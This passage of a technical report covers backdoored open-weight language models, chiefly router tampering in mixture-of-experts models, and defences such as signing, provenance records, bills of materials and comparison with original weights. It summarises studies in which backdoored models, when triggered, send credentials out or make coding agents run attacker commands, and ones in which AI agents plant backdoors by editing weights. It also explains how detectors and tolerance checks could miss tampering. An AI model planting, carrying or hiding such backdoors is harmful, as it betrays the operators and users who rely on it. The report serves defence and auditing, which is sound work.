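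### What attackers could do in autumn 2026

ProjectDiscovery, which sells security software, built a backdoored version of Qwen2.5-7B and ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger appeared, the model sent the project's credentials to an outside server. It did this on all 50 triggered prompts and behaved correctly on all 50 ordinary ones. The whole experiment cost less than $50, including roughly $8 for the final training run, which took about two and a half hours.

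These results show that the backdoor worked, but they are weaker evidence for the company's claim that almost nothing in use today would detect such a model. With no misfires in 50 ordinary prompts, the true misfire rate could still be as high as about 6%, which an operator with heavy traffic would soon notice. The theft also requires network access, which an operator can block.

The model contained only the address of the harmful program. Whoever controls that address can therefore change what the attack does, even months after the model is downloaded, and no one could tell by inspecting the weights what a future version will do.

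Qwen2.5-7B is a dense model that fits on one graphics card. Training a model of Kimi K3's size would cost far more, but an attacker may not need to train one. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of the thousands of small units, called neurons, that make up the final feed-forward network. The backdoor makes an agent run an attacker's command when the trigger appears anywhere in the text it reads.

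The researchers could refine the edit using recorded agent sessions, some with the trigger and some without. The table shows how well the refined version worked.

| Model | Neurons edited | Sessions used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

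The paper describes Qwen3.6-27B as equally vulnerable, which seems too strong given these figures, but a backdoor that works half the time is still dangerous in an agent that runs unattended for hours. None of the edited models in the table ran the command in the ordinary sessions the researchers tested.

The edits also barely affected ordinary predictions. Average KL divergence in these four tests ranged from 0.0022 to 0.018. On text typical of the original model's output, that would raise a perplexity of 9.10 to between about 9.12 and 9.27. Tampering with Mixtral's router raised perplexity from 9.10 to 12.20, though on different text.

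Very few weights had to change. In a model with Mixtral's hidden size of 4,096, seven neurons have about 86,000 weights, roughly a twelfth as many as Mixtral's routers. A router's small size therefore does not rule out a backdoor. However, these neurons write directly to the model's output, whereas a router can only choose among experts.

Zeng and colleagues also had AI agents build detectors for their attack. Without a copy of the original model, the detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints and 9.7% of the clean ones. That could help an operator checking one model, but it would produce too many false alarms for a hub to handle. If 170 of a hub's 170,000 models had this backdoor, the detectors would catch about 155 of them and wrongly flag about 16,500 clean models.

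Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents this as evidence that advanced AI agents can find suspicious edits. That is encouraging, but the detectors depend on an unusual structure that this attack leaves in a few neurons and that a tampered router would not have.

AI agents can help attackers too. In February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up on its own with the central idea behind Zeng and colleagues' attack. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Bagchi (2026) then asked Claude agents to plant backdoors in models that process both images and text. The agents inspected the weights and edited them directly, without training. Their backdoors worked on 93% to 100% of triggered inputs in content moderation and on 78% to 100% in reading text from images, while the models stayed accurate on ordinary inputs.

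Nobody has reported the same result for a router, but Bagchi's experiment weakens the argument that attacks on weights are rare because they need unusual skill. An attacker might be able to have an agent do much of the work still needed for triggered rerouting.

Related work from two companies also appeared in November 2026. Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before an operator deploys them. An adapter's file normally lists the matrices it changes, so an operator can see immediately whether the router is among them.

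### BadEngram and a different kind of gate

On October 13, 2026, Pillar Security published its research on BadEngram, which it called a new attack surface in open-weight models. The name refers to Engram, a memory module from DeepSeek that works alongside the experts in an MoE model. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Zeng and colleagues describe the module as a huge table in which the model looks up short sequences of tokens, and they test it in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

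Engram includes a gate that adjusts how much a retrieved entry counts, because stored information is useful only when it fits the context (*Paper Summary #17*, 2026). This gate does not choose experts, so BadEngram is not router tampering in the sense used here, even if it alters the gate.

A defender would need to know whether an attacker had changed the table or the gate. A changed table entry does nothing until the model looks it up, so ordinary tests would probably miss it. Engram looks up each sequence in several places at once. With eight lookups, each among a million slots, an unrelated sequence would have about an 8 in a million chance of reaching any of the altered slots.

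However, the table could also reveal the trigger. An auditor with the original could find the changed slots, then calculate which token sequences lead to them without running the model. At 10 million calculations a second, checking all 1.02 billion two-token sequences from a 32,000-token vocabulary would take less than two minutes. The same search by sending prompts to a model took about 118 days in the earlier example. A tampered gate would be harder to interpret because its effect also depends on the context.

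Independent confirmation would be valuable, because Pillar has a commercial interest in the threat. On the same day, it published a guide comparing 12 vendors of security for AI agents. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) is not independent confirmation because, according to its disclosure notice, an AI assistant drafted it from the company's announcement before an editor checked it.

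The same caution applies to the other security vendors. They have a financial reason to choose alarming examples and to present the risk as larger than their tests can show, though this does not make a working demonstration false.

### Who is exposed

Anyone who runs a quantized, fine-tuned or abliterated model has to trust both the original developer and whoever modified it. Choosing models by the developer's country therefore gives only limited protection.

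Avoiding Chinese models would protect an operator from tampering by their publishers, but a redistributor could still add a backdoor to an American model. Chinese models could also be hard to avoid. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported that most large American open models released in the first seven months of 2026 were modified versions of Chinese ones. An operator would need to know where a model originated and who had modified it since.

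## Signatures, provenance records and comparison with the original

A digital signature lets an operator verify who published a checkpoint, and a provenance record can identify the original model and describe how the checkpoint's maker changed it. Neither proves that the weights are harmless, so the operator may also need to compare them with the original model's weights.

### Signing a checkpoint

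A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one router weight gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a different file with the same hash as the original. Two people can therefore confirm that they hold the same 90-gigabyte checkpoint by comparing 64 hexadecimal characters.

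The operator has to get the correct hash from a source an attacker can't alter. Signatures make this easier, because the operator needs only the publisher's public key and can reuse it for the publisher's later models. But the operator must still check whose key it is, since an attacker can sign a tampered model with their own key.

The main scheme designed for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). An industry group's guide, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), recommends it and explains the steps:

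1. The publisher hashes every file in the model.
2. The publisher lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the list.
3. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model's own files stay the same.
4. The operator checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The manifest covers configuration files as well as weights, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, so changing the number of experts per token would make the check fail. An operator should also reject files that the manifest doesn't list, because an added Python file could replace the routing code.

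A signature works best against someone who alters the model after publication. Even an intruder who controls a hub can't sign a replacement without the publisher's private key.

A redistributor's signature shows who made a fine-tuned or quantized version, but not whether they planted a backdoor. One of NVIDIA's examples is a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. To check whether they match Meta's release, an operator would need a signature or hash from Meta.

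A dishonest original publisher can sign the tampered model. Google (2025) notes that the guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on Hugging Face. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) describes a prototype on Google's Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload. Such a system would presumably also sign a tampered model uploaded from a stolen account.

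Publishers elsewhere seem to sign models rarely. Verma and Patel report this in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article for the security company Trend Micro, but give no count. If most untampered models are unsigned, a missing signature is not evidence of tampering.

### Build records and bills of materials

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how a build system produced a file. Sigstore, a project that makes signing tools, uses signatures against tampering after publication and SLSA against tampering during the build. For a fine-tuned model, a build record could identify the exact base model, the training data, the software and the settings.

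How far a provenance record can be trusted depends on who makes it. A redistributor who trains the model on their own computers can sign a false record. If an independent service runs the training and signs the record, the redistributor can't easily hide a step, but they can still supply poisoned data.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is an inventory of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. The two main file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were originally developed for ordinary software. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of recommended contents, including a model's producer, version, hash and lineage (the models it derives from).

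The lineage entry is the most useful one for investigating a router, because it identifies the original to compare with. The hash entry can cover the weights, the model file or other related files, so two accurate inventories could list different hashes for the same model, and the settings that control routing might not be hashed.

| Measure | Someone alters the published files | A redistributor tampers while modifying the model | The original publisher tampers |
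|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | The check fails | Identifies the redistributor | The check passes |
| Build record | The hash does not match | Exposes an undeclared step if the record is independent | Helps only if outsiders can check the record |
| Bill of materials | Exposes the change if the operator has an authentic hash | Names the original for comparison | May identify the training data |

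Official bodies mostly recommend these measures without requiring them. In March 2026, New Zealand's NCSC and agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), issued *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. It advises organisations to require AIBOMs, check hashes and signatures, and keep a registry of the exact model versions they have tested and approved. It also warns that such checks do not cover changes made before publication.

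The same guidance suggests pruning, compression and fine-tuning to reduce some kinds of poisoning. BadMoE largely survived pruning and fine-tuning on clean data in Wang and colleagues' tests, so operators should not rely on that advice against this kind of backdoor.

In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and others published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which covers software in general. Its new entries include a hash for each component and the inventory author's signature (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is broader and stresses data provenance, traceability and relationships with third parties, according to *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026).

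### Whether a quantized copy matches its original

A signature on the original weights does not cover a quantized copy, because quantization changes the bytes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could repeat the quantization and get an identical file. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers.

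None of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the process. For 148 of them, the original weights and calibration data were available in principle, but a full description of the software build was not.

The researchers tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, all with models of at most 7 billion parameters. With only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one. They reproduced seven after adding two missing details. The first was how much precision each matrix kept, which the GGUF file records. The second was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third.

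They also tried to recreate a calibration file from the same text and model. None of its 186 entries exactly matched the original, and using the recreated file changed 141 of the model's 335 matrices. A publisher therefore needs to supply the original calibration file.

When exact reproduction fails, an auditor can't simply accept small differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that about 2 million small edits to a model with 1.5 billion parameters could pass as ordinary variation between computers. They also made targeted edits that passed all three of their statistical checks yet changed the model's completion of "the opposite of hot is" to "hot".

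The same problem would affect a quantized router. Suppose the router has 4,096 weights per expert and each weight is off by a small amount $d$. Random errors mostly cancel and typically shift the expert's score by about

$$d\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

while errors that all push the same way shift it by

$$d\sum_j |x_j|$$

If the entries of the hidden state $x$ are similar in size, the second figure is 64 times the first. A tolerance set to accept ordinary rounding errors could therefore also allow a large deliberate change in routing.

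Checking whether a quantized model can be reproduced exactly can expose tampering by the quantizer, but not tampering in the original weights, because honestly quantizing tampered weights gives the same result every time.

### Comparing the router with the original

An auditor can often check the router exactly even when the rest of a derivative is hard to verify. The steps are:

1. Find the exact version of the original that the redistributor used. Download it from its publisher and check its signature, or a hash from a separate source.
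2. Compare the routing settings, including the number of experts per token and whether the layer rescales their weights. Read any custom code.
3. Match the tensors, the arrays that hold the weights. File formats may rename them, transpose them or store several experts together.
4. Compare every router weight and any bias on the experts' scores.
5. Compare the scaling weights that act on the hidden state just before the router.
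6. Ask whether the declared modification should have caused the differences.

Expert numbers are arbitrary, so swapping experts 3 and 5 along with their router columns leaves the model working exactly as before. Swapping only the columns sends tokens to the wrong experts. When matching experts to the original, the auditor must therefore check that each expert has moved with its column.

The fifth step closes a gap that a comparison of router matrices would leave. Many transformers multiply each entry of the hidden state by a learned number before the MoE layer. If $\hat{x}_j$ is the entry before scaling and $g_j$ is that number, the score for expert $i$ is

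$$s_i=\sum_j g_j\,\hat{x}_j\,W_{ji}$$

Doubling $g_j$ has the same effect on the scores as doubling row $j$ of the router matrix. The experts also receive the scaled hidden state, so changing $g_j$ gives an attacker less precise control than editing the router itself, but it can still redirect tokens.

The comparison needs only about 2 megabytes of data for Mixtral's routers. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives the position of every tensor, so a program can download only the tensors it needs. Liu and Tsai used the same kind of partial download to read GGUF headers, fetching 8 to 16 megabytes per repository.

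An auditor can't check a partial download against a hash of the whole file. A manifest with a separate hash for each tensor would solve this. The Coalition for Secure AI already suggests hashing extremely large files in portions.

Checking a random sample of the weights would be much less efficient than checking every router weight. Liu and Tsai calculate the chance that a random sample includes at least one altered block. If Mixtral's weights are divided into blocks of 256 and someone has altered the router weights for one expert in one layer, only 16 of about 182 million blocks have changed. The auditor would have to check about 17% of the model for a 95% chance of finding one of them, whereas all the router weights together make up only 0.002% of the model.

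The declared modification determines how to interpret the result:

| Declared modification | Expected router |
|---|---|
| Re-upload or lossless format conversion | Same values |
| Quantization that leaves out the router | Same values |
| Quantization that includes the router | Values the auditor can reproduce from the original |
| LoRA training that leaves out the router | Same values |
| Abliteration | Normally the same values |
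| LoRA training that includes the router, or full fine-tuning | Different values |

Quantized copies often keep the router at higher precision. The main program for making GGUF files, llama.cpp, normally leaves router matrices unquantized. The auditor can confirm this in the file's header. If the router is in 32-bit format, the auditor can compare it exactly with the original, because that format can represent every value in the common 16-bit formats.

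Fine-tuning tools differ more in whether they change the router. Full fine-tuning updates every weight the user hasn't frozen, so it usually changes the router. LoRA changes only the matrices the user selects, typically those in the attention layers and the experts. Unsloth's training software left the router out by default when it added Qwen3's MoE models in 2025, but the user can always include it, as Zhang and colleagues did.

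A changed router is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering. If one fine-tuned model in 1,000 has a malicious router and 10% of honest fine-tuners also change the router, only about one changed router in 100 is malicious. If only 1% of honest fine-tuners change it, about one in 11 is malicious.

Comparing a fine-tuned model's router with the original would be much more informative if fine-tuners stated whether they had trained the router. If they said it was unchanged, anyone with the original could check this in seconds, and a false claim would be strong grounds for rejecting the model. If the router did change, the auditor would have to rely on the statistical comparisons described earlier, which have not been tested on a tampered router.

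An unchanged router does not clear the rest of the model, and BadMoE would pass this check.

### Merged models and missing originals

Some publishers merge several models into one, often by averaging their weights. For two parents $A$ and $B$, a simple merge gives

$$W_{\text{merged}}=\lambda W_A+(1-\lambda)W_B$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of parent $A$. An auditor with both parents can repeat the calculation. If the publisher hasn't stated $\lambda$, the auditor can estimate it, because in Mixtral a single number has to fit all 1,048,576 router weights. Suppose almost all of them fit an equal merge, but one weight is 0.20 in the first parent, 0.40 in the second and 0.36 in the merged model. The expected value is 0.30, so that weight needs an explanation.

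More complicated merges are harder to check. Some methods randomly discard part of the changes from each parent, so the auditor also needs the random seed. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that lineage can be hard to document after merging or extensive retraining. Some MoE models combine several dense models and add a new router, which has no original to compare with.

The publisher may also have deleted the original. If its signature is still available, the auditor can verify a copy from any source, even an untrusted mirror, and use it as the reference. If not, the auditor may be able to identify the original router by comparing derivatives from unrelated fine-tuners. If five derivatives have identical routers, that router is probably the original, unless all five started from the same tampered copy.

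### When the original publisher is the suspect

If the original publisher may have tampered with the model, outsiders have to examine how the publisher made it.

Signed training records can help an honest company catch a dishonest employee. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again when the company publishes it, because someone could alter it in between. Records are weaker evidence against the company itself, which could falsify them. But if it had to publish hashes of intermediate checkpoints during training, it could not easily invent a different history later.

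Auditors could also rerun part of the training from one saved checkpoint to the next. If the records divide training into 1,000 stretches and the publisher tampered during one of them, auditors who rerun 10 at random have only a 1% chance of picking that one.

The rerun might not match exactly even if the publisher was honest. Liu and Tsai found that different computers can produce different bytes from quantization, which is a much shorter calculation than training. In an MoE model, rounding can also change which expert the router selects when scores are nearly tied, so that token trains a different expert. The auditor would have to accept some differences, which might leave room for tampering.

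A perfect rerun of training would reproduce any backdoor that came from poisoned data. It would also reproduce a backdoor planted through rigged random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs, if the auditor reused the publisher's numbers. Auditors would therefore need to inspect the data, and the random numbers would have to come from a source the publisher doesn't control.

Semgrep, which sells code-security tools, argues that independent auditors should be able to check the data, filtering and training stages. Confidential access could let them do this without revealing trade secrets. They would still have to search an enormous amount of text for what might be a few poisoned examples, so an audit could make tampering riskier for the publisher but could not rule it out.

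### Whether provenance should be mandatory

Buyers can't easily distinguish a careful redistributor from a careless one, so redistributors may gain little from keeping records voluntarily. Mandatory records would also help after someone found a tampered model, because investigators would need reliable lineage information to find the derivatives that had inherited the tampering.

Friedman and Leiserson propose phasing in the requirement. Government contractors would first keep an internal inventory of their AI components. Officials would have 540 days to agree with industry and others on the minimum contents of an AIBOM, then another 180 days to start requiring one in contracts. Suppliers would have to state what they didn't know, such as who had modified a model. A false inventory could then amount to a breach of contract.

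These rules would not cover a hobbyist who uploads a model for free. Verma and Patel would have the hubs take more responsibility by enforcing signing, requiring lineage information and keeping a permanent log of uploads and changes.

At 1 gigabyte per second, hashing a 1-terabyte checkpoint takes about 17 minutes, and OMS can hash several files at once. This is a short delay for someone who publishes a model, but it may be inconvenient for a company that reloads models constantly. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that signing on ordinary processors is too slow to repeat at every stage, and proposes using GPUs instead.

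Detailed training records are a much greater burden. Friedman and Leiserson note that many large developers treat their data and model lineage as trade secrets. They also warn that if each customer demands a different kind of AIBOM, suppliers will have to prepare the same information several times and may oppose the rules altogether. This is a good reason to agree on a short common list first, but that list should still include a hash and the name of the base model.

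Any fixed cost would be hardest on small developers. A download threshold could exempt most of them, because so few repositories account for nearly all downloads on Hugging Face. A rule for the top 1.5% would cover about 45,000 of the site's 3 million models. But a company could still choose a rarely downloaded model for sensitive work, and a new upload would be exempt until it reached the threshold.

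Hubs could also do much of this work, since they already hold the files. They could calculate the hashes, compare each MoE derivative's router with that of its declared original, and show the result on the model's page. The developer would only have to name the original and say whether training included the router.
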